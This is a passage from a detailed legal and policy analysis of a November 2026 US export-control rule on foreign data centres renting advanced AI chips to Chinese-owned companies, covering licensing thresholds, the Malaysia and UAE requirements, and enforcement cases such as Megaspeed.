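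BIS made one concession for shipments already under way. A&O Shearman reports that goods in transit on 19 November may arrive under the old terms if delivery is complete within 30 days, by 19 December 2026.

### Checking the data centre's own checks

The licence requirement depends on the seller's "knowledge". Under Note 3, a seller that wants to show it lacked this knowledge must obtain, and be able to give BIS, "sufficient information from the foreign data center" about the data centre's checks on its customers. Those checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

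The note refers to information about the checks and does not expressly demand a list of customers. A seller might therefore accept a description of the operator's procedures and a summary of the results, without names. Operators would prefer this, since a chip seller usually supplies their competitors too. However, the information also has to be enough to verify compliance, and a bare assurance that the site has no large Chinese customers verifies nothing. To apply the threshold to the Johor site, a seller needs to know at least:

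- how many advanced chips the site has, and whether it shares work with other sites
- how much capacity each customer can use, including through resellers
- where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and who else owns or controls them
- whether any customer trains or supplies models for a restricted company
- how often the operator repeats its checks.

The last question matters because the seller is responsible for what it knows at the time of the transaction. The operator's answers for a delivery in January may be out of date by the next delivery in June. The seller should also keep the answers. The export regulations generally require companies to keep records for five years, and without those records a seller would struggle to prove that it had asked the right questions.

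### Why a refusal counts as knowledge

If the operator will not or cannot answer, and the seller cannot resolve that red flag, the presumption of knowledge in Note 3 means the seller must apply for a licence.

Without this presumption, a seller would be safer with a secretive customer than with one that might disclose a Chinese tenant. The ordinary definition of knowledge already covers a seller that wilfully avoids the facts, but BIS would have to prove the avoidance. Under Note 3, BIS only has to show that the seller did not get enough information.

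A seller can sometimes resolve the red flag by adding up the site's computing power. A site with only 300 B200s has 10.8 million TPP, so it cannot supply restricted companies with more than 12 million unless it has links to other sites. At a larger site, the seller could ask an independent auditor to inspect the customer files and confirm the total, or get the customers' names directly from the operator's resellers. BIS would probably accept either if the evidence were good, but it would not accept a second letter from the operator repeating that its customers are confidential.

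The presumption is harsh on an operator that has no restricted customers but has promised its customers confidentiality. The operator can renegotiate those contracts or let the seller apply for a licence, but both take time. Still, the presumption puts the burden on the company best placed to get the information, and without it the rule would depend on sellers choosing to ask about an operator's customers.

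### The notice to the buyer

Under § 744.24(e), a seller that ships without a licence must give the buyer a warning, according to Legal 500. Jones Day writes that the warning must state that using the chips to supply restricted companies above the threshold will require a licence, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must obtain it from BIS. The National Law Review adds that the seller must tell the buyer to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance.

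The notice makes it hard for an operator in Johor to claim later that it did not know an American rule applied to the use of its machines. The duty to give notice also applies to reexporters and transferors, so a distributor in Singapore that receives the notice from a server maker must pass it on to the operator. A seller would be wise to put the notice in the sales contract so that the buyer signs it.

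Lawyers differ on what the seller must do after delivery. Legal 500 describes "a continuing monitoring obligation", under which a party that later learns of a restricted use may have to notify BIS or seek authorisation. The National Law Review advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures can detect later changes, but places the duty to obtain authorisation on the owner, operator or other party that makes the transfer. The second account fits the structure of the rule better, because a seller that has been paid no longer decides who uses the chips. The difference may be small in practice, because a seller that learns of an unlicensed use cannot ignore it when the operator places its next order, and repairing the chips could itself be a violation.

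### Existing customers and the February deadline

The Johor operator was already supplying 28.8 million TPP to a Chinese-owned firm when the rule appeared. Under § 744.24(b)(3), it must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026, by 17 February 2027, to continue. The clause applies to operators that provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies, but the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose. A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to count anything above 12 million TPP as significant, and WilmerHale interprets BIS's position the same way.

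A&O Shearman also refers to a 90-day "license application window", which could mislead an operator. BIS's text requires the operator to *obtain* the licence within those 90 days, so an application on 16 February would be too late. The regulations give officials up to 90 days to resolve an ordinary application or refer it to the President, and some delays do not count towards that limit. On 4 December 2026, 75 days remained, so an operator that had not yet applied could not count on an answer before the deadline.

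As a fallback, the operator could cut the Shenzhen group's firm from 800 chips to 333, which would keep the supply at about 11.99 million TPP, below the threshold. The tenant would lose nearly three-fifths of its capacity and might claim damages, so the operator should check whether the contract allows it to reduce the service when the law changes.

The 90 days apply only to services that an operator was providing before the rule came out. An operator that signed a contract on 10 November but planned to connect the customer in December was not yet providing a service, so it probably needs a licence before it starts. It is less clear how the rule treats an existing customer that wants more chips. If the Shenzhen group's firm asks for another 400 in January, the operator will have to take them from local customers and put them to a restricted use. That looks like a new in-country transfer,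 which needs a licence at once, whatever happens to the original 800 chips.

### Small tenants, upgrades and two tenants together

Now suppose that the Johor operator's only restricted customer rents 300 B200s. Those chips total 10.8 million TPP, which is below the threshold, so § 744.24 requires no licence. But the margin is only 33 chips. If the customer also rents 50 B200s at another of the operator's sites, and the two sites work as one, its total rises to 12.6 million. Replacing the original 300 B200s with the same number of newer B300s, at 54,000 TPP each, would also exceed the threshold, raising the total to 16.2 million. Operators therefore need to track each restricted customer's TPP and check it before an upgrade.

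Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer found it unclear whether an operator must add together the computing power of unrelated Chinese-owned tenants. For example, two tenants with 300 chips each have 10.8 million TPP apiece and 21.6 million together. BIS's wording is inconsistent. According to the National Law Review, § 744.24(a)(1) counts computing power that a data centre provides to or for "companies". BIS's preamble instead refers to power provided "to or for an entity", which suggests counting each customer separately.

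An operator should add up the chips rented by all its restricted tenants unless BIS tells it otherwise. The regulation's text sets one total for a data centre, and it carries more weight than the preamble. WilmerHale likewise describes BIS as counting the access that companies within the rule's scope receive. Counting each tenant separately would make some sense if BIS is worried about one company training a powerful model, because a tenant with 300 chips does not become more dangerous when an unrelated company rents another 300. But it would also let twelve unrelated Chinese companies rent 333 B200s each, or 3,996 of the 4,000 chips in Johor, without the operator needing a licence.

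The older control in § 744.23(a)(3), as BIS interprets it, depends instead on whether one restricted company uses more than half of a site. The table applies both tests to the 4,000 chips in Johor.

| Restricted use of the site | Aggregate TPP | Share of the site | § 744.24 | § 744.23(a)(3) as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenant with 300 chips | 10.8 million | 7.5% | No licence | Not covered by the 50% example |
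| Two unrelated tenants with 300 each | 21.6 million | 15% | Probably a licence | Not covered by the 50% example |
| One tenant with 800 | 28.8 million | 20% | Licence | Not covered by the 50% example |
| Twelve unrelated tenants with 333 each | 143.9 million | 99.9% | Probably a licence | Not covered by the 50% example |
| One tenant with 2,400 | 86.4 million | 60% | Licence | Covered |

### How BIS will decide applications

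BIS will review applications under § 744.24 case by case, which is more favourable than its policy for selling the same chips. A&O Shearman reports that BIS presumes denial of sales to China above the January 2026 policy's performance limit, and a B200 is well above that limit. If the Shenzhen parent applied to buy 800 B200s, BIS would therefore presume denial, but it would consider the Johor operator's application to rent the parent the same 800 chips on its merits.

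The difference makes some sense. A licence for a rental can limit the number of chips and the length of the contract, and BIS can require the operator to cut off a customer that breaks the terms. BIS has no such control over chips already in Shenzhen. A persuasive application would probably name the customer's owners, describe the work, cap the capacity and offer regular records of use. But "case by case" leaves unclear whether a commercial language model for Chinese consumers is acceptable work, and most applications may depend on the answer.

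Each licence also covers a specific transaction, so permission for the Johor operator to continue serving its tenant would probably not cover the seller's delivery of the 1,000 new chips. The two companies should agree early on which of them will apply for each licence.

### The report for recommender systems

If the Chinese-owned tenant uses its 800 chips only to rank products or videos, the exemption for recommender systems can apply. Holland & Knight explains that the exporter, reexporter or transferor has to submit the report online with the details required by § 744.24(b)(2). A seller that relies on the exemption without reporting has shipped without a required licence.

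The company that files the report may struggle to confirm that it is accurate. The seller never sees the tenant's software, and an operator that rents out bare machines cannot see it either. Both rely on what the tenant tells them, so a careful seller would want a written commitment that the tenant will use the chips only for the stated purpose and will give notice before that purpose changes.

It is also unclear who should report an arrangement that began before the rule. The Johor operator has only continued to serve its tenant, so there may be no exporter or transferor to file a report. The operator's safest course is to file the report itself before 17 February.

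### "Is informed" letters

Section 744.24 also allows BIS to send "is informed" letters, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. BIS may notify companies individually, or notify everyone by amending the regulations, that specified items present an unacceptable risk of being put to a restricted use or diverted to one.

BIS can require a licence by letter, whether or not the seller knew of a problem. Suppose that five firms in Singapore each rent 300 B200s in Johor. Their ownership papers show no connection with China, but American intelligence suggests that one company in Beijing is behind all of them. The seller has done its checks and has no reason to suspect anything. If BIS writes to the seller, the seller still needs a licence from then on for the items in the letter. BIS can send such letters quickly and without revealing its evidence, which also makes it hard for a company to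 respond if it thinks BIS has made a mistake.

### Malaysia and the four other countries

Even if the Johor operator had no Chinese customers, the seller would need a licence for the 1,000 new chips. The rule adds a separate requirement, in § 742.6, for advanced chips and servers sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable, meaning that chips could be passed on to buyers who could not get a licence. The requirement has no computing threshold and applies whatever the chips will be used for. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

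BIS will review these applications case by case too. According to the National Law Review, it will consider the effect on American security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the host country's export controls, and that country's cooperation with BIS on enforcement. An operator can do little about the last two. For example, a well-run data centre in Johor could lose its chips because Malaysian officials failed to stop smuggling elsewhere.

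Most licence exceptions are unavailable, but License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing is available in some circumstances. It covers the development, production and storage of advanced computing equipment, but not the use of that equipment to train or run models. It therefore matters to chip-packaging and server factories in Malaysia and neighbouring countries.

The words "or within" extend the licence requirement beyond imports to in-country transfers. If the Johor operator sells 100 used B200s to a company in Kuala Lumpur, the sale needs a licence. A change in end use also counts as a transfer, so on a literal reading the operator might need a licence to move chips from one local customer's weather forecasts to another's language model. BIS is unlikely to want an application every time a cloud company reassigns a server, and it should confirm that § 742.6 does not apply to such ordinary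 changes.

### The exclusion for American companies

An American cloud company with a site next door to the Johor operator can receive 1,000 B200s without this licence, because the exclusion covers any shipment whose ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. In return, the supplier must report to BIS every month under § 743.10. Each report identifies:

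- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number and classification
- its TPP, the quantity and the date.

The report is due on the first business day of the next month, so for chips that leave on 31 December 2026 it is due on Monday 4 January 2027. The supplier must have its paperwork ready before the chips leave, because it cannot collect the parent companies' names over a weekend.

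The reports should give BIS a good record of where American companies have installed chips, but they may not show who rents the chips, because a cloud customer is not an end user. The exclusion also does not affect § 744.24, so an American company with Chinese-owned tenants above the threshold needs the same licence as a Malaysian company in the same position.

The rule is also unclear when one company owns the chips and another uses them. If the Malaysian operator buys the chips and leases the whole cluster to an American cloud company, the consignee is Malaysian, but the American company might count as the end user. The word "or" suggests that one American party is enough. BIS's summary refers more narrowly to chips "destined to companies headquartered in" the United States, so a supplier should get BIS's view before relying on the lease.

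### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is not one of the five countries, but advanced chips sent there can still need a licence. Holland & Knight describes a new requirement with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. A&O Shearman explains that, with the AI Diffusion Rule gone, the worldwide licence requirement has reverted to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with some exclusions, and to the Emirates. D:1 and D:4 list countries that raise concerns over national security and missile technology. The requirement applies to the Emirates only to the extent that a separate BIS rule of July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, would otherwise require a licence.

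The word "new" is a little misleading here, because BIS has required licences for advanced chips to the Emirates since October 2023. The Emirates also gets much better terms than Malaysia. A&O Shearman reports a presumption of approval for the Emirates and for D:1 and D:4 countries, while applications for the five countries get case-by-case review.

That presumption applies to the Emirates as a shipping destination. Section 744.24 applies there as it does everywhere else abroad, so an Abu Dhabi operator whose Chinese-owned tenants rent the equivalent of 800 B200s needs the same data-centre licence. The table compares deliveries of 1,000 B200s to sites in different places, and none of the sites has a Chinese parent company.

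| Site | Licence because of the destination | Licence under § 744.24 if restricted tenants exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator in Johor | Yes, reviewed case by case | Yes |
| American operator in Johor | No, but monthly reports | Yes |
| Emirati operator in Abu Dhabi | Yes, with a presumption of approval, unless all parties have prior approval | Yes |
| Japanese operator in Japan | No | Yes |
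| Any operator in Texas | No | No |

### Data centres in the United States

The last row shows the rule's largest gap, which arises because the rule relies on exports and in-country transfers. Although § 744.24 applies to "any destination worldwide", the National Law Review points out that Note 3 refers to the "foreign data center" and that the preamble describes data centres outside the United States.

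The Shenzhen group's firm could therefore leave Johor in February and rent 800 or even 8,000 B200s in Texas without a licence under this rule. It could probably take the finished model home as well, because the rule removed the control on model weights. It would need a licence only if some other restriction applied to the customer or the work. An American cloud company with sites in both places has a commercial reason to suggest the move.

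No federal rule yet requires a data centre in Texas to identify its foreign customers, so BIS may know more about Chinese tenants in Johor than about those in Texas. A defender of the November 2026 rule could argue that domestic sites are less worrying because American officials can subpoena their records or obtain a court order to shut off a customer, but those powers help only if officials know whom to investigate.

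American sites might count towards the threshold if they are linked to foreign ones. Suppose a Chinese-owned firm rents 300 B200s in Johor and 300 in Texas from an American cloud company that runs them as one pool. Neither half exceeds the threshold, but together they do, at 21.6 million TPP. The definition of linked data centres that Legal 500 quotes does not mention location. If the Texas chips count, the Johor chips need a licence, and the cloud company could avoid that requirement by moving the Johor chips to Texas. BIS may prefer to count only foreign sites, which would be more consistent with the rest of § 744.24.

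### A permitted customer that trains for a restricted company

The other difficult case involves a customer that passes every ownership check. A software firm in Kuala Lumpur, with only Malaysian shareholders, rents 800 B200s in Johor. A retailer in Shenzhen is paying the firm to train a language model, but has no account with the data centre and never logs in.

The preamble extends the rule to customers that train models for a D:5 company, so it covers this arrangement, although Holland & Knight notes that the exporter must have reason to know of the training. The regulation's wording supports the extension, since a data centre that supplies computing power to train the retailer's model provides that power "for" the retailer. If BIS had left such contracts out, any Chinese developer could have hired a foreign firm to do its training.

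But the checks in Note 3 would not reveal the contract. They cover who owns and controls the data centre's customers, and the Shenzhen retailer owns nothing in Malaysia. A seller could therefore collect perfect ownership records and still supply a restricted use. The seller would probably not be liable if it had no reason to know, but if a site has several small firms that do contract training, it should ask who their clients are. The operator could also require customers to declare any work for companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

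The rule is also hard to apply when a firm finds a buyer only after training a model. If the Kuala Lumpur firm trains a model at its own expense in January and sells a copy to the retailer in June, it had no Chinese client while it was using the chips. A&O Shearman describes the restriction as covering a customer that "trains or supplies models" for an end user in a restricted place, which might include the sale. But by June the data centre cannot ask for a licence for computing power it supplied in January. The clearest test would be whether, during training, the client had a contract or had promised to buy the model.

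Research partnerships and free models raise similar doubts. If a university in Singapore trains a model jointly with a company in Beijing, the company benefits from all the chips but does only some of the work. If the university instead publishes the weights, Chinese companies can download them like anyone else. Treating every open release as providing a model to a D:5 company would be a stretch, and would bring back some of the weight controls that the same rule removed.

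### Guidance since publication

As of 4 December 2026, BIS does not appear to have issued any guidance or FAQs on the rule. Law-firm alerts from early December, including Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's of 3 December, describe the rule but mention neither.

Guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 31 May 2026 gives the Johor operator little protection. In it, BIS (2026) wrote that bona fide data-centre operators that otherwise complied with the regulations did not have to stop using or servicing their chips "because of this guidance, until further notice". The assurance covered only the effect of that document and did not approve any particular rental. The November rule, which sets its own deadline for existing services, is also very likely the further notice that BIS had in mind.

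An operator can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The regulations set a 30-day target for replies, but the company that asked about cloud computing in October 2008 waited until January 2009. An operator can also submit a comment by 19 January 2027, but BIS does not have to respond before the licence deadline four weeks later. The Johor operator's 800-chip tenant is over the threshold however the rule is read, so applying for the licence is more urgent than either step.

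## Detecting and punishing evasion across borders

Much of the November rule depends on what data-centre operators and their customers tell chip sellers, and some of them will lie. BIS then has to find out who is using the chips in a data centre in Johor, for example, and punish a company that may have no office, staff or bank account in the United States. American prosecutors have more experience with cases of moving chips into China, which is a different offence from renting them out abroad and leaves different evidence.

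### Smuggled chips and rented chips

A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China, describes smuggling cases. In one, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates were indicted in March 2026. Prosecutors accuse them of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China and using dummy servers and fabricated documents to deceive auditors. In another case, warehouse workers relabelled Nvidia chips under an invented brand and declared them as adapters.

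In the committee's largest example of renting, ByteDance reportedly used the operator Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. Those chips have an aggregate TPP of about 1.3 billion, 108 times the November threshold. The committee, writing before the rule came out, described such rentals as a gap in the law.

An inspector can detect smuggling by counting chips and finding that some recorded as being in Johor are missing. When an operator rents out access to its chips, they stay at their recorded location, and the evidence is in contracts, login records and payments. An operator can therefore pass an inventory check while violating § 744.24.

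In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said that 17 defendants had been charged in six investigations. All of these cases involve allegations of semiconductor smuggling, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

### What Megaspeed bought and what investigators suspect

The suspicions about Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, involve both smuggling and renting. The company began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company, became its sole owner that November. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg described Megaspeed as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming business and said it had become South-East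 Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. At an illustrative $40,000 for a chip and its share of the server, $4.6 billion would buy 115,000 chips.

US officials suspect that some of this hardware went to China. In early 2026, Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request. An unnamed official quoted in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) said the police found server racks that had apparently never been unpacked, but no GPUs. He also said investigators believed much of Megaspeed's hardware had passed through Indonesia to China, possibly by private jet.

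Shipping records partly support this account. Reuters reviewed trade data showing that the Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026, according to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026). But if those chips were not at the site that police searched, they may have been in the space Megaspeed also rents in an industrial estate outside Jakarta. The claim about China rests on one anonymous official.

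The suspected rentals took place in Malaysia, where Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre belonging to the local company YTL, according to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). Alibaba's Singapore company Apex Enterprise Solutions had also provided financing through Speedmatrix, which pledged its IT equipment and intellectual property as collateral. If the chips stayed in Johor, nobody smuggled them. Whether the arrangement was lawful before November 2026 depends on BIS's disputed reading of its 2023 rule.

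The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. The next month, BIS agents and Singapore police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

Singapore police had begun their own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations in server purchases. Police and prosecutors found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed those offences, citing the limited information they had received from the United States and other countries. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in Megaspeed and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom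 has been in the country since the investigation began.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and neither US department has announced charges against it. Its purchases are well documented, but there has been no public finding that it broke American export rules.

### The blacklisting of seven companies

On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the export regulations, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The six are Swiftdata and Apex in Singapore; Speedmatrix and MSFusion in Malaysia; Megaspeed (Thailand); and PT Megaspeed International. BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but The Business Times identifies it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, and Malaysia's trade ministry says the company does not operate in Malaysia.

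BIS based the listing on a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. That standard requires much less proof than a fine or a conviction. BIS did not name the products or the suspected recipients.

Alibaba called Apex's addition to the US export blacklist "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Apex obtains computing capacity in South-East Asia for Alibaba. If that is all Apex did, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may have blacklisted it for diversion in order to stop it from renting computing power.

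The listing's scope is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that the listing lacks the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made products that contain American technology. The omission could matter because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. BIS replied that supplying any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever it was made, and a Commerce official said existing rules already cover AI chips shipped abroad, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. That answer is more persuasive for advanced chips, which have their own rules, than for ordinary foreign-made parts.

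The listing came 17 months after Nvidia's "no sell" decision. McGuire, quoted in RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), said Megaspeed kept buying chips in the meantime. The shipping records, which run into 2026, are consistent with that claim. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated security warnings.

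The delay was probably partly political. BIS had added no company to the list since October 2025. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, the government had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

### Hidden owners

Company records can quickly become less useful for tracing ownership. Megaspeed listed MSFusion as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 MSFusion's only shareholder was WFCT Cayman Holdings. A chip seller that checked the Malaysian register would find that name but would have to look elsewhere to learn who controls the Cayman company.

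Repeated ownership checks and BIS's "is informed" letters can catch some of these changes. The Select Committee also wants Congress to pass the STOP Shells Act, which would write into law BIS's rule extending restrictions to subsidiaries majority-owned by blacklisted companies.

That bill would not affect owners that BIS has not blacklisted, or owners with a minority stake. It would also miss influence through debt. Apex's financing gave an Alibaba company a claim on Speedmatrix's equipment, and such a lender may gain control of the servers if the borrower cannot pay. A careful seller should therefore ask who finances an operator as well as who owns it.

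### Resale beyond the provider's view

YTL, whose building Speedmatrix reportedly used, said its Johor sites supplied space, power, cooling and connectivity. It called reports that its data centres helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". YTL's description of its role is compatible with the New York Times report, because a company that houses another's servers may not know who logs in to them.

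Contracts that require each reseller to name its customers and accept audits can help detect evasion. A landlord can also act faster than a regulator. In April 2026, Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended its contract and gave its 68.4 megawatts of power, enough for about 55,000 H100s, to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

Each company in the supply chain usually audits only its own customer, relies on documents that the customer supplies, and loses income if it finds a problem. Sales figures do not make up for these weak audits. A JPMorgan report cited by NDTV Profit found that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the export controls began, but a billing address does not show where the chips went, let alone who rents them.

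### Workloads spread over several providers

A restricted company that openly rents less than the November threshold at each of several unlinked data centres breaks no rule. If it rents under different names at data centres that are counted together, it is evading the rule, but each contract may look harmless on its own.

To find such arrangements, a government would need every operator to report its large customers, their ultimate parents and the TPP each one uses. BIS has no register of this information, and its new monthly reports do not cover tenants. Even with a complete register, officials would have trouble matching tenants whose names and owners differ on paper, and a Malaysian register would leave out capacity in Indonesia. BIS would also have to amend the rule to count the total across unconnected sites.

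### Uses that change after installation

An operator may tell the truth when it buys chips and then assign them to a restricted company six months later. An inspection shows only how the chips are being used on the day of the visit. BIS can require regular usage reports as a condition of a licence, but an operator hiding a restricted use will not have applied for a licence.

The operator's own staff are more likely to notice the change. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A fine the size of the $36 million penalty that BIS recently imposed on the German company Bosch would earn an informant between $3.6 million and $10.8 million.

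But an informant would receive nothing if a foreign operator never paid its fine. The bill also forbids employers to retaliate, but an engineer in Johor might find that hard to enforce against a Malaysian company. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of each credible report, so it would need more investigators.

### Operators with no presence in the United States

BIS can put the most pressure on a foreign operator by denying it new chips. An operator that wants to keep up with its competitors has to buy a new generation every few years, and BIS can refuse to license the sale. This threat matters less to an operator that already has the chips it needs, because it can keep renting out hardware installed in 2026 for several more years.

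Entity List designation makes spare parts and software updates harder to get. BIS also warns that any transaction with a listed company raises a red flag, which may deter banks and suppliers. But the listing does not take away Megaspeed's existing chips or forbid every company to do business with it.

Penalties work best against companies with American assets. Cadence Design Systems, a California software company, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales of chip-design software to a Chinese military university. A Malaysian operator with no assets in the United States could ignore a fine, although BIS could then bar it from receiving American goods. Prosecutors could charge its managers, but they would have to wait for them to travel or persuade another country to extradite them.

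The Select Committee complains that "tight statutory caps" limit civil penalties. The maximum for each violation is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. That can be a large sum for a shipment of servers, but it is unclear how to value a change of use. If an operator reassigns 800 B200s to a restricted company for 90 days, the chips might be worth $32 million, but renting them out at an illustrative $3 per chip per hour would bring in about $5 million. The maximum penalty would be $64 million based on the chips' value and about $10 million based on the rental income. BIS should state which value it will use.

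BIS also encourages voluntary self-disclosure by treating it as a reason to reduce a penalty. These disclosures give BIS records from abroad that it could hardly obtain otherwise. An operator that made an honest mistake and wants more chips has good reason to come forward, but one that deliberately hid a customer has much less, because disclosure could lead to criminal charges.

### BIS's officers abroad

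In early 2025, BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad and an annual budget of $191 million for all its work. Congress increased the budget for 2026, but the Select Committee still described export enforcement as under-resourced that year.

Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating in November 2026. If two officers spent three days at each operating site once a year, the visits would take 330 officer-days, or the time of about one and a half full-time officers. BIS could therefore staff these inspections, but tracing the owners and clients of every tenant would take far longer.

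More officers would help, and so would independent auditors, provided the operator did not choose them. BIS also needs the host country's consent and assistance. Its agents visited Megaspeed with Singapore police, and Indonesian police carried out the search on the FBI's behalf. A government that wants to protect its data-centre industry may be slower to help. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of Malaysia's approved investment in the first nine months of 2026.

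### Malaysia's permits and disclosure requirements

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, tranship or move in transit any high-performance AI chip of US origin. The rule targets smuggling. A Malaysian investment bank expected "zero impact" on data centres that kept their chips in the country, according to The Sun Malaysia's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres*.

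The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, made the same distinction on 12 November 2026 when reporters asked him about Speedmatrix. He said he could not see which law would justify an investigation if the company had bought GPUs for its own use in data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day his ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that Malaysia was investigating the company by 18 November. Johari said that day that he had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data-centre tenants.

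Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. The duty to declare GPUs will cover only chips subject to US export controls. The government expects to introduce its data-centre bill in 2027, so the law will not be in force by BIS's February deadline for operators.

Electricity and import figures are easier to collect than customers' names, but they don't show whether a tenant has a Chinese parent company. Tom's Hardware, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), argued that power use could expose discrepancies but that it was "virtually impossible" to calculate the number of accelerators from it.

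Johari has said the ministry will collect customer information too, although it did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. Confidentiality agreements are one reason. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), said most operators had promised not to disclose their clients, and recommended a secure channel for reporting to the authorities. A law requiring disclosure could override those promises, at least for contracts under Malaysian law. The Malaysian government could then confirm to BIS that a site was below the threshold without naming its customers. BIS would have to trust the answer, and might still want the names if it suspected several tenants had the same owner.

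Malaysia has responded faster to the blacklisting. On 24 November, the trade ministry said that the national investment agency would advise every data-centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. The advice goes further than the Entity List, which does not by itself require a Malaysian landlord to end a lease, but the ministry did not announce a penalty for ignoring it.

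### Singapore's investigations

Singapore has mainly used its laws against false statements. In early 2025, police raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and charged three in a separate case. Police alleged that a shell company called Luxuriate Your Life had posed as the final user of Nvidia-powered servers. These laws work well against smuggling because buyers commonly lie about where the servers are going. They are less useful against an operator that truthfully tells its supplier it will rent the servers to a Chinese company.

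After BIS announced the November rule, Singapore's government said it was studying the details and talking to affected companies, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. The Megaspeed case suggests that the United States could get more cooperation from Singapore by sharing more information. Singapore's police said a lack of information from abroad had weakened their case against Alice Huang, and BIS could share customs and sales records without waiting for a new law.

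### Nvidia's sales policy

Nvidia can cut off a customer without the evidence or procedure a government needs. In November 2026, CNBC reported from unnamed sources that Nvidia would not sell chips to companies that rented more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The Financial Times had reported that Nvidia earlier told cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business. The earlier limit covered only new business, so a company could meet it while most of its older capacity still served Chinese firms.

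Staying within either limit is not enough to comply with the November rule. An operator with 16,000 H100s could rent 8,000 to Chinese firms without exceeding 50%, but 8,000 is more than ten times the threshold. Leon reported that some sellers have since refused to supply cloud companies that have any Chinese customers, possibly for this reason.

Nvidia also has limited control over who buys its chips, because it sells many of them through server makers. Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary received Nvidia hardware from suppliers including Giga Computing, a subsidiary of the server maker Gigabyte. A "no sell" list can stop such sales only if every server maker and distributor follows it and recognises the buyer's affiliates.

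Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the customers it is supposed to investigate. Jensen Huang defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. An accurate count would be evidence against smuggling, but it would not show who was renting the chips.

### Checking where a chip is

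On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Operators install a program on their servers, and the program sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery, but it has not announced any penalties for operators that refuse.

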